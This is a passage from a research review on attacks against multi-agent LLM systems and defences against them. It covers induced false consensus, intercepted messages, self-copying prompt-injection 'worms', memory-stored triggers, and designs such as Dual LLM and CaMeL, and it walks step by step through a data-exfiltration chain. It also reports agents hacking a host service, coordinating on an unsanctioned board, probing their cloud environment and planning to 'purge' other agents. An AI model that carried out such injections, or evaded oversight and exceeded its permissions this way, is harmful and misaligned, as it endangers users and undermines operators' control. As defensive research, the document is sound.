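A false claim can also become more credible to agents because they see it repeatedly. This differs from conformity because it doesn't require a majority, and one agent could make the same claim five times. Some attackers include instructions telling agents to copy the message, but repetition is common in chats even without them because agents quote earlier posts when they reply.

People tend to rate a statement as truer after seeing it several times. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether models do the same. It repeated statements in a simulated social media feed and compared the models' ratings of those statements with their ratings of unseen ones. The test covered 100 statements and produced 336,000 ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest.

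The four models responded differently to repetition. Like people, Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements as truer but not higher in other respects. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on everything. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and was mildly sceptical of repeated statements. Repetition alone may be able to produce a false consensus, but this evidence is weak because all four models are small and they only rated statements, without acting on them. In real chats, repetition is usually mixed with conformity because several agents repeat the same claim.

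### False authority

A third possibility is that agents defer to a participant whose title suggests rank or expertise. The experiments disagree about how much this matters.

In *Belief in Authority* (2026), researchers gave one agent an authoritative role name and left the others as members of the general public. The others came to agree with that agent more. Expert titles increased agreement more than official ones such as judge or manager, and in tests with DeepSeek R1, agreement with experts stayed above 95%. But agreement did not keep rising from turn to turn, as it would if the title were gradually persuading the others. The researchers concluded that the agent with the title held its position while the others were too ready to agree. If so, a stubborn agent might be nearly as persuasive without a title.

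Two other studies found that status had less effect. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave the persuading agent either the higher or the lower status in a conversation. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which showed one of the strongest effects, persuasion succeeded 30.9% of the time with high status and 25.0% with low. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), researchers randomly named one group member the instructor and the rest students. The instructor did not dominate the group, and the instructor label did not help when the instructor was right.

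Apparent competence may matter more than a job title. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which capable peers, or users who seemed to be experts, overrode an agent's correct reasoning. The evidence for false authority is weaker than the evidence for conformity, and removing grand job titles from a chat may not make it safe.

### One agent with a false belief

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large experiment on false claims in a shared chat. Five agents discussed a fact for three rounds, and all of them could read every message. The researchers had edited the internal parameters of one agent's model so that it believed something false, for instance that a baseball player's sport was football. They had also trained it to support its claims with evidence. This agent received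 the same harmless prompt as the others, so it spread the falsehood without any instruction to deceive.

The table shows how often the other agents gave the false answer afterwards, depending on when the altered agent spoke.

| Model | Altered agent speaks first | Random order | Altered agent speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42% | 49% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 57% | 49% |
| Gemma 7B | 51% | 56% | 22% |

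Ju and colleagues say that speaking first spreads a false claim better than speaking last because the first speaker frames the discussion, but with Llama 3, speaking last worked better. The claim spread further over successive rounds. Malicious falsehoods, such as one describing the player as a beggar, appeared in only 10 to 18% of the other agents' answers, which they attribute to the models' safety training.

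False claims were accepted more often when they came with evidence, even when a model had invented the evidence. Vicuna accepted a bare false answer 48% of the time and the same answer with invented evidence 87% of the time. Gemma already accepted 96% of the bare answers, so evidence could raise that rate only slightly.

In a larger group, a smaller share of agents accepted the claim, but more agents accepted it in total. With Vicuna, 46% of the other agents gave the false answer in a group of two, compared with 29% in a group of ten. On average, that is about 0.5 agents in a group of two and 2.6 in a group of ten.

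The false claim also persisted after the chat ended, because some agents saved the conversation in a searchable store and later used it to answer questions. On the set of facts in the table, these agents gave the false answer 27 to 51% of the time, depending on the model and how many saved passages they retrieved. Clearing the transcript after an attack would not have removed the saved copies.

These results are dated. The models were small even for 2024, and Gemma scored 13.7% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would give about 25%. The attacker also had to supply one of the agents, which this report's threat model does not allow. Even so, an unaltered database agent that treats a planted record as true would be in a similar position to the altered agent.

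Newer models remain vulnerable when no agent has the full evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent saw part of what had happened and the group had to work out the rest. One deceptive agent reduced recovery of the truth by 44.4 percentage points with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 37.9 with Grok-4.5. For GPT-5.5, the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 36.5 to 51.3 points. The deceiver led some agents to a false conclusion and left others uncertain. About 85% of the deceiver's eventual effect on how often a majority found the truth was present as soon as the agents could read each other's testimony. Shu's judges similarly converged mostly in their first round of debate.

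*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) shows that a false claim can spread in a group discussion even when the agents' underlying model can detect it with all the evidence. When researchers gave GPT-4.1 a complete news article and a false post about it, the model identified the falsehood every time. They then split the truthful evidence among several GPT-4.1 agents and added one malicious agent with the false post. The honest agents together had enough evidence to refute the post, but the malicious agent still spread the claim, suppressed true evidence and moved the others towards its position. In Anthropic's tests, groups had similar trouble pooling scattered facts even without a malicious agent.

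### Altered messages

Someone who can access the connection between agents can attack the system without using a hostile agent or a planted record. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts the messages sent to one agent. A separate model reads these messages and writes instructions that push the agent towards the attacker's goal, adjusting them as the conversation continues. The other agents receive only genuine messages, including the misled agent's replies.

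This attacker is stronger than the one in the report's threat model, who can plant content but can't intercept messages. Interception is most plausible when agents run on different servers. In a group chat where each agent keeps its own copy of the conversation, an attacker can alter one copy without changing the others, and nobody sees the difference.

He et al. compared several arrangements of agents running mainly on GPT-4o. In the chain, three agents passed their work along in sequence. In the complete arrangement, three agents could all read each other's messages, and a judge model drew the final answer from their discussion. The table gives the attack success rates in AutoGen when the second agent was the victim.

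| Attacker's goal | Chain | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| A specific wrong answer to a biology question | 93.1% | 43.9% |
| An extra function hidden in a program | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| A refusal to answer a biology question | 96.3% | 94.9% |

Open discussion more than halved the success rate for wrong answers but did not reduce it for the attacker's other two goals. The wrong answer was easy to notice because the attacker wanted a letter four places after the correct one, such as E instead of A. The extra function left the rest of the program working, which gave the other agents less reason to object. So a shared chat helps when its members can recognise the error from what they already know.

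The attack also succeeded more often when it targeted a later speaker. When the attacker altered messages to the third agent instead of the second, success on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. The third agent spoke after the other two, so they probably had less opportunity to correct it before the judge decided. In Ju's experiment, speaking last made the claim spread less well for two of the three models. But that experiment measured what the other agents believed, while this one measured the final answer, so a late message may convince fewer agents and still determine the result.

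More persuasive wording also raised the success rate, from 13.6% at the lowest of three levels of persuasiveness to 43.9% at the highest. Claimed expertise, evidence and forcefulness all changed together between levels, so the test can't isolate the effect of claimed expertise.

The attack also worked on two systems that write software. It succeeded 76 to 100% of the time in MetaGPT, a chain with no step for checking or correcting messages. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45 to 69% of attempts through the technology officer or programmer agents, but never through the chief executive or product officer agents. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase, which left the chief executive and product officer agents little room to introduce code.

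### Robots that share one planning prompt

Some systems go further than a shared transcript and put every agent's information into a single model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested one such system, LLaMAR, in a simulated kitchen. At each step, one call to GPT-4o-mini received all the robots' observations and chose an action for each robot. The user wanted bread, lettuce and a tomato put in the fridge. The attacker used a false safety notice, which one robot would see in the room, to try to make the robots break a mug and an egg.

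The study covered 252 runs, including tests on single robots. The team tests had five runs per condition, and the prompt always listed the robots' observations in the same order.

| Team | Robot that saw the notice | Other robots that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots | First | Second, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Two robots | Second | None in 5 runs |
| Three robots | First | Second in 3 of 5 runs, third in 3 of 5 |
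| Three robots | Third | None in 5 runs |

The first robot could get later ones to join in, but a later robot never got an earlier one to do so. With five runs, a difference between five and none is convincing. But in a later repeat of the first condition, the second robot joined in only three of five runs, and a difference between three and none could be chance.

Nagaraja and colleagues argue that this pattern occurs because the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reaches the second robot's observations. That doesn't fit a single call, in which the model reads the whole prompt before writing any action. The model may instead tend to keep the first robot on the user's task and give the attacker's work to a later one. Even when both robots saw the notice, the second averaged 7.2 hostile actions per run, compared with 2.4 for the first. The researchers didn't swap the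 robots' positions, so they can't tell whether position or something else about the first robot caused the difference.

One recommendation is to put agents that read untrusted text last in a shared prompt. This may limit which agents take part in an attack, but it doesn't stop the attack. When only the third robot saw the notice, the team still carried out at least part of the attacker's task in all five runs.

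In 13 of the 30 multi-agent injection runs (43.3%), the team completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Someone who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack. The count appears to include runs in which the robots broke only one of the two objects, because the researchers counted all five runs in one condition as successful attacks even though the robots broke an average of 80% of the targets.

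The equivalent figure for single robots was 12.5%, but that average includes less effective attack texts and a harder goal. With the same text and goal as in the team tests, a single robot finished the user's task in 2 of 10 runs, so it completed both tasks in at most 20% of them. The gap between teams and single robots is therefore smaller than it first appears, but teams still completed both tasks more often. A team can divide the work, with one robot continuing the user's task while another carries out the attack.

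In the single-robot tests, falsely claiming authority made the attacker's message more effective than a plain order, but giving a plausible reason helped more. The robot carried out 35% of the attacker's list after a plain order, 50% after a message posing as a system override, and 65% after the false safety notice.

Giving each robot its own model call stopped the second robot from joining in, but the robot that saw the notice still obeyed it. The robots also still shared a memory, which gave the attack another route. A new attack text that presented the damage as part of the second robot's own job entered the shared memory in all five runs. In four of those runs, the second robot began citing the false danger as its reason for putting food in the fridge, and in one of the four it eventually broke the egg. A monitor that watched only the robots' actions would have missed the problem in the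 other three.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, and even without an attack the teams finished the user's task in only two of five runs, so the percentages are weak evidence about current robots. An attack can reach the agents through a shared prompt or memory whichever model they use, but it is unknown whether a stronger model would follow the notice.

### Connections that nobody designed

All these experiments start from a known arrangement of agents, but agents in use may find ways to communicate that are not in the design. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the investigation found that about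 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board.

The designed graph had no connections between those agents. If every agent could read every other agent's posts, the real graph had up to 1,200 × 1,199 connections, or about 1.4 million. A developer who wants to know how far a false claim could spread has to check which messages the agents actually read, because the designed graph may leave out the most important route.

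## Injected instructions that copy themselves between agents

A hostile post in a group chat reaches the agents that read the chat. If the post also contains an instruction to repeat it, it can spread further, because each agent that obeys passes the text to whoever reads that agent's messages.

An agent reads the injected instruction, for example in an email. It does what the attacker wants and also copies the instruction into something it writes, such as a reply or a file. The next agent to read that output does the same. Researchers often call such text a worm, after the computer programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. An agent is infected once it holds the instruction and is likely to pass it on.

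Suppose Mark's record in the example system contains an instruction to quote the full record in any message about him. The database agent quotes the record to the supervisor, the supervisor includes it in a request to the messaging agent, and the messaging agent emails it to payroll. If payroll uses an assistant that reads the email and files a note in its own database, the instruction has entered a second system that no developer connected to the first.

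The instruction stops spreading if an agent ignores it, does the attacker's task without copying the instruction, or paraphrases it so heavily that the next agent has nothing to obey.

### When copying turns into an outbreak

A simple model borrowed from the study of disease shows when such a text will spread. Let c be the number of agents that an infected agent contacts, and p the chance that each contact produces another infected agent. The average number of new infections per infected agent is then

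R = c × p

If an infected agent contacts four others and has a 30% chance of infecting each, R is 1.2. Each generation of infections is on average 20% larger than the last, so after ten generations the total averages about 32 agents, including the first. If the chance is 5% instead, R is 0.2 and the total averages 1.25 agents (1/(1 − 0.2)).

Many outbreaks die out by chance even when R is above 1. If each agent contacts four others and has a 30% chance of infecting each one, the first agent infects nobody 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the chain eventually dies out in about 60% of cases. An attacker who plants the text in five separate places would have about a 92% chance of starting at least one lasting outbreak.

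In a chat of n agents, each post reaches n − 1 others, so R = (n − 1)p. It exceeds 1 when

p > 1/(n − 1)

The threshold is 25% in a chat of five agents, 11% in a chat of ten and about 1% in a chat of 100.

A supervisor reduces the number of contacts between agents. Suppose one of four sub-agents picks up the instruction. It can infect only the supervisor, which may then infect the other three. If each contact has a 30% chance of passing on the instruction, the average number of further infections is 0.3 × (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 0.57. In a group chat of five agents with the same 30% chance, the first post alone infects 1.2 agents on average.

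The model assumes that every infected agent makes the same number of contacts, always with clean agents, and that p is the same for every language model and at every hop. It also assumes that contacts are independent and that infected agents never recover. In a single chat, the first post containing the injected instructions reaches every agent, and clean agents soon run out. Copying therefore matters most when agents belong to several groups or keep the text after someone clears the transcript.

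Current models resist many injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average against the three GPT-5.6 models. If p were 3.77%, an infected agent would need 27 contacts to bring R above 1. But those tests did not measure self-copying, and p can be much higher for an attack tuned to a particular model.

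### Early worms and LLM Tagging

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built an early worm of this kind, Morris II. IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진* describes how it spread through AI email assistants. The worm arrived in an email, which the assistant stored in a searchable database. When the assistant later replied to another customer, it retrieved the stored text and wrote a reply that could infect the recipient's assistant. The researchers demonstrated this in a controlled setting with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA.

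In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari applied the idea of self-copying instructions to multi-agent systems. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a later study of worms in shared documents, credits them with demonstrating spread through direct messages between connected models. Their result is now dated with respect to particular models, but supervisors and group chats depend on the same kind of messages.

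Lee and Tiwari also proposed a defence called LLM (large language model) Tagging, in which the program labels each agent's output so that the next agent can distinguish it from the user's words. The label identifies only the last writer, so in the example system it would show the supervisor that a report came from the database agent, but not that a stranger wrote one of its sentences. If the label is ordinary text, an attacker may also be able to imitate it, as happened with the markers between messages in the role-spoofing tests.

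### Breeding ideas that spread through a coding team

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) examines whether agents would spread an idea because another agent persuaded them to adopt it. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents holding it to pass it on. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, tested this first in a small programming team and then in a long chain of brief encounters.

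The researchers could not predict which wording would spread, so they used an evolutionary search. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variations on a pool of prompts. They tested each variation on groups of agents and scored it by how well it spread, and Kimi then used the results to write a new generation. The researchers chose Kimi because Claude models refused the task.

The programming team had six agents, each running for 30 turns. They took jobs from a shared list, worked on the same files, and could send each other private messages. One agent started with the mind virus in its system prompt and could only send messages. This attacker is stronger than the one in the report's threat model, who cannot write an agent's instructions, although the other five agents started without the virus.

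Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four kinds of belief. Two, concern for the welfare of whales and of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end, the researchers warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it a turn to update its memory file. They counted an agent as infected only if that file clearly advocated the belief, which is a stricter test than whether the agent had politely discussed it.

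Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Belief in AI welfare spread with every model except DeepSeek V3.2, which did not record it in memory, apparently because of limited ability. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones.

In one run with Haiku 4.5, the team left its assigned work to design software for translating whale calls. It also planned to contact whale researchers but couldn't because it had no email. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents infected with a belief in AI supremacy probed the cloud service hosting them, though this happened in only one of 20 trials. Agents more often wrote programs to spread their new beliefs or keep them active, and they commonly discussed converting or "purging" the agents that had not joined.

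The connections between agents made a large difference. When the first agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass the idea to the rest, few adopted it. In the fully connected team, the first agent had done much of the spreading itself. A high infection count in a small group can therefore come from one persistent sender, without the repeated copying that a large outbreak needs.

### Surviving a context reset

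To test repeated copying, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain in which two agents meet, exchange messages and then lose their contexts, keeping only their files. The program adds one of these files, SOUL.md, to the agent's system prompt at the start of every session, an arrangement taken from the personal agent OpenClaw. An agent that writes the other agent's text into its own SOUL.md will therefore receive that text as part of its standing instructions in its next session.

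The researchers infected the first agent and ran many separate meetings between it and clean agents. The agents infected in those meetings then met new clean agents, and so on for up to ten hops. The researchers kept the number of meetings at each hop fixed, which let them measure p without simulating a growing number of agents. They counted a new infection only if the agent's files contained the idea and would probably make the agent spread it again.

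The beliefs from the programming team did not transfer reliably to the chain, so the researchers bred new versions. Many of these changed as agents retold them. One message about American dominance began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology. After several hops it was still spreading, but it had lost the attacker's idea and become a remark about depending on the stability of the Linux system the agents ran on.

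The search found that asking each agent to copy part of the message word for word limited this drift. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole SOUL.md when asked. Haiku 4.5 changed that file less readily, and the benign beliefs spread between its agents through extra files instead.

A second set of four mind viruses instructed agents to save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly mark files in a programming tool, delete a user's files, or run an unknown installation script. All four spread with both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, infection rates stayed mostly constant. An attempt to breed a virus that stole secrets failed on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

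Where an agent stored the text strongly affected whether it passed it on:

| Agent trying to spread the text | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the spreading agent | Failed because of the receiving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

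By the formula above, R exceeds 1 with two contacts when p is 55%, but it takes six when p is 17%. Agents that kept the text in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it when they started a new session. A developer who stops agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore remove the most effective place to store the text, which 88% of the later infected agents had used in the tests.

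Many successful texts shared an odd vocabulary of resonance, nodes and persistence, mixed with science fiction. Kimi used the same themes just as often when it wrote mind viruses from scratch, so the themes come largely from the model that wrote the texts. Removing the themes made the texts less effective on average, but the researchers also bred versions without them that spread well, and a filter that searched for those words would miss these versions.

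### Which agents resisted, and what a warning did

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action viruses. Even when the researchers put one in the first agent's SOUL.md, that agent deleted it and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the programming team, was about as susceptible to these viruses as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability does not predict its resistance well.

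Agents with no defined role were infected by the viruses more often than agents with work to do. Work protected agents mainly by distracting them. An infected agent would find its unfinished project files and fail to pass the message on. This protection is fragile, since an agent that finishes its project may reread the instruction. Telling agents that they were on a social network also lowered infection rates substantially, because they trusted the messages less.

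Adding a one-paragraph warning about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" to the clean agents' standing instructions had the strongest effect. Agents with this warning were almost completely immune, and the evolutionary search failed to find a virus that overcame it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the virus from its SOUL.md.

A warning can slow an outbreak even if some agents never receive it. If a share v of agents is immune and contacts are random, R falls to cp(1 − v), which is below 1 when

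v > 1 − 1/(cp)

With four contacts per agent and a 30% transmission rate, protecting just over 17% of agents would be enough. At the 55% rate measured in the chain, with the same number of contacts, about 55% of agents would need protection. The calculation assumes full immunity, which the researchers found only in a simplified setting and mostly with two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5. They had chosen these models because they were fast and easier to infect.

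### Documents as carriers

Agents can infect each other through shared documents, without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates people who each have a private assistant and who send each other ordinary documents. One assistant reads a report containing an injected instruction and stores the instruction in its memory. Days later, when its user asks for an unrelated document, the assistant copies the instruction into it. A colleague's assistant then reads the new document.

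This set-up is closer to the report's threat model. The attacker writes one document and cannot access any assistant's memory or control later tasks. In the main experiments, though, the attacker also runs an outside service. The injected instruction tells the assistant to send every new document through that service, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack. The assistant needs to remember only the attacker's goal and the instruction to use the service, so rewording disrupts the attack less than in the chain of agents.

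With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60 to 80% of agents in the larger simulations, through chains of up to eight hops. In OpenAI's own tests, ordinary indirect injections succeeded against the same model only 2.94% of the time. The two figures measure different things, since an assistant in the simulation may receive several infected documents and only one has to succeed. The attack was also stronger because the researchers had another AI agent refine the text for each target model until it survived two hops, although they tested it on goals and documents not used in the refinement.

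The simulated workplaces and households had 3 to 12 assistants. On average, each assistant received 1.2 documents from others at the lightest workload and 4.6 at the heaviest. If each document had an independent chance p of infecting its reader, R would exceed 1 only when p was above 83% at the lightest workload and 22% at the heaviest. The same attack could therefore die out under a light workload but spread under a heavy one. The real thresholds would be higher, because documents that an assistant handed off before it was infected can't spread the attack.

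Blocking the assistants from contacting unknown services removes the mechanism behind the study's main result. The study also describes a version that relies on the assistants alone, in which the text degrades at every hop as they summarise, paraphrase or omit parts of it. OpenClaw, which the researchers used to run the assistants, lets agents fetch web pages by default and has no list restricting which public sites they may contact.

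### What GPT-Red found

OpenAI found self-copying injections in its own models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained to find weaknesses before release (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the discovery on 27 June and published it on 25 September. At the time of the discovery, OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 against hostile inputs, according to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026). OpenAI had set the attacker the goal of making the model both carry out a hostile task and repeat the injection where others could read it.

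In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email. The email contained a hidden request to quote the whole message in the reply, so the assistant's reply passed the request on to the recipient. In another case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the injected instructions into a file. A third attack led an agent through a series of messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injected instructions.

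The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. Neither Cross nor CBINEWS gives a success rate. In the published examples, a single agent copies the text, but no second agent reads and copies it in turn. The examples show that p can be above zero for these models, but R can't be estimated from them.

The email case is still a useful test of the warning in *Mind Viruses*. Quoting the original message in a reply is normal office practice, unlike rewriting one's own standing instructions at a stranger's request, so an agent warned about self-spreading ideas may not be suspicious of a quotation. OpenAI has added self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, and expects this to make future models more resistant to such attacks.

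### Instructions that wait in memory

A stored instruction can cause harm long after the agent reads it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) calls this a delayed trigger attack. The agent saves the instruction in one session and carries it out in a later one, after the program has discarded the first conversation. The test requires this deletion to show that memory preserved the instruction, because otherwise the agent could read it in the earlier conversation.

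Getting an agent to save hostile text appears to be easier than getting it to act on that text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested agents working alone. The hostile text entered memory 98% of the time on average, and the agents later acted on the stored text 60% of the time. A developer who looks only for harmful actions would miss many agents that already hold the instruction.

In the spread model, memory also increases the number of contacts an agent makes while infected. An infected agent that meets four new agents a day, with a 5% chance of transmission each time, has an R of 0.2 if it forgets the instruction overnight. If it keeps the instruction for six days, with the same chance of transmission, it makes 24 contacts and R rises to 1.2.

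An experiment with eight simulated worlds illustrates the delay. Each world had ten agents, which used tools, talked to each other and kept memories for 16 days, according to the science news site Techno-Science. The researchers exposed them to hidden instructions, false information and other agents' private memories, and none of the worlds resisted all three.

Some agents recognised the hidden instructions as dangerous and warned their neighbours, but then kept interacting with the content. Some also saved it. In one case, agents returned to a malicious address from memory about 46 hours later, so nearly two days without visible harm is not enough to declare a system clean. Techno-Science does not name the models or say how often this happened, and a single return visit does not show that the instruction was copying itself.

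Cleaning up is harder when agents can reinfect each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that someone would have to reset most infected agents at once, because any that remained could spread the injected instructions back to the others. In systems like OpenClaw, where each sub-agent keeps its own copy of inherited memory, the clean-up would have to include the sub-agents.

### Spread outside the laboratory

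The high infection rates all come from simulations. The closest thing to a field test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined its activity and found several attempts to start mind viruses, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

Their own experiment suggests why. In their local imitation of Moltbook, the evolutionary search that had worked in the chain failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the virus. They achieved moderate spread with Gemini 3 Flash only by adding an ordinary computer virus. Once an agent ran the attacker's script, the script overwrote SOUL.md, so the agent no longer had to agree to copy anything.

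At least one widely used product has had a flaw that could have let a worm spread. The security company Radware found that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT use a connected inbox to send the attack onward, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. TechRadar does not report that anyone exploited it.

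IBM likewise reports that nobody had found Morris II outside the laboratory, and that its creators did not test it on public email assistants. OpenAI said in its September post that it had seen no sign of self-copying injections in real security incidents. These accounts document attempts and an exploitable product, but none describes a self-copying instruction that kept spreading between agents in real use. Some cases could have gone unnoticed, since the copies may sit in private mailboxes and memory files that outside researchers cannot inspect.

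Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. Breeding one takes money and effort, and it may fail on another model. Attackers also have easier options. In many current teams, one compromised agent already gives access to the machine all the agents share, and on a public network an attacker can flood the site with posts. The researchers expect self-copying to become more useful as companies deploy more specialised agents, because the agent with the permissions an attacker wants may be several agents away from any text a stranger can write.

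## Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

Most of the attacks described so far work because the same model reads untrusted text and decides what to do next, so the text can influence the decision. The defences in this section give these two jobs to different models, or settle the decisions before any model reads the text. They protect a single agent well, but they can fail when one agent sends a message to another.

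### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, called the controller, carries out the privileged model's instructions and stores the results.

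The privileged model refers to untrusted text by variable name and never receives the text itself. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1 and get a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to show $VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can write a misleading summary but can't send or delete anything.

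Willison allows one exception, for answers chosen from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". The controller can check that the quarantined model's answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model, but it must never pass free text. In the same post he warned against chaining, which supervisors and group chats do at every step. Chaining means feeding one model's output into another model's prompt, and the output can carry the injection with it.

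He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### Fixing the plan before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the model lists all its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the program then allows only those calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John. A prompt injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

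The program has to impose the restriction early enough. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof-checking program to study agents in which the model may attempt calls outside the plan and a monitor allows or denies them. If each injection can trigger only one call, and the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an attacker could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data, an injection can't make the agent's messages reveal anything they would not have revealed anyway. If the agent reads a hostile email and then a secret, and loses its sending tool only afterwards, the injected call can take place in between. But an agent that loses its sending tool as soon as it reads an email can't reply to that email.

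Some widely used products use the same model to plan actions and read outside content. Google said in December 2025 that the Gemini model planning actions in its Chrome browser reads web pages to choose its next step, which makes it "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection". Google added a separate model that checks the planner's actions, an idea it took partly from the two-model pattern.

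### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it extract a different one, and the privileged model will then call for the right steps with the wrong recipient. This attack changes the data flow, meaning the values that pass from one step to the next, but not the order of the steps.

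The DeepMind researchers closed the gap with a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call tools, as well as the quarantined model when it needs to extract something from a text. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

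Each value carries labels called capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so it carries their label. If the policy allows emails only to trusted addresses, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

People have to write these policies, and users who face constant approval requests tend to stop reading them. Policies can also block legitimate work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests for single agents. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, each run three times. Across the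 two models tested, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them.

In two of those five successes, the plan was too permissive. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. Although the plan was complete before the agent opened the file, it let the file's author decide what the agent would do.

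### How database text becomes an order

CaMeL treats whatever arrives as the user's request as trusted. But in a supervisor system, a sub-agent's "user" is the supervisor, whose message may contain text from a database. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested this with a system in which a supervisor directs a database agent and a notification agent that can send email and Slack messages. All three are complete CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2, with no security policies.

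The user asks the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted a record in the database that asks for the applicants' details to go to an outside email address. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The supervisor's planner writes a program that gets the applicant data from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise it, and asks the notification agent to send the summary.
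2. The database agent's planner writes a program with one query. The result contains the planted instruction, but the planner never sees the result.
3. The supervisor's program receives the data as a labelled variable. The quarantined model summarises it, and the instruction survives in the summary.
4. The supervisor's program inserts the summary into a sentence that tells the notification agent to send it to Julie.
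5. The notification agent's planner reads the whole sentence as its user's request. It writes a program with two calls, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

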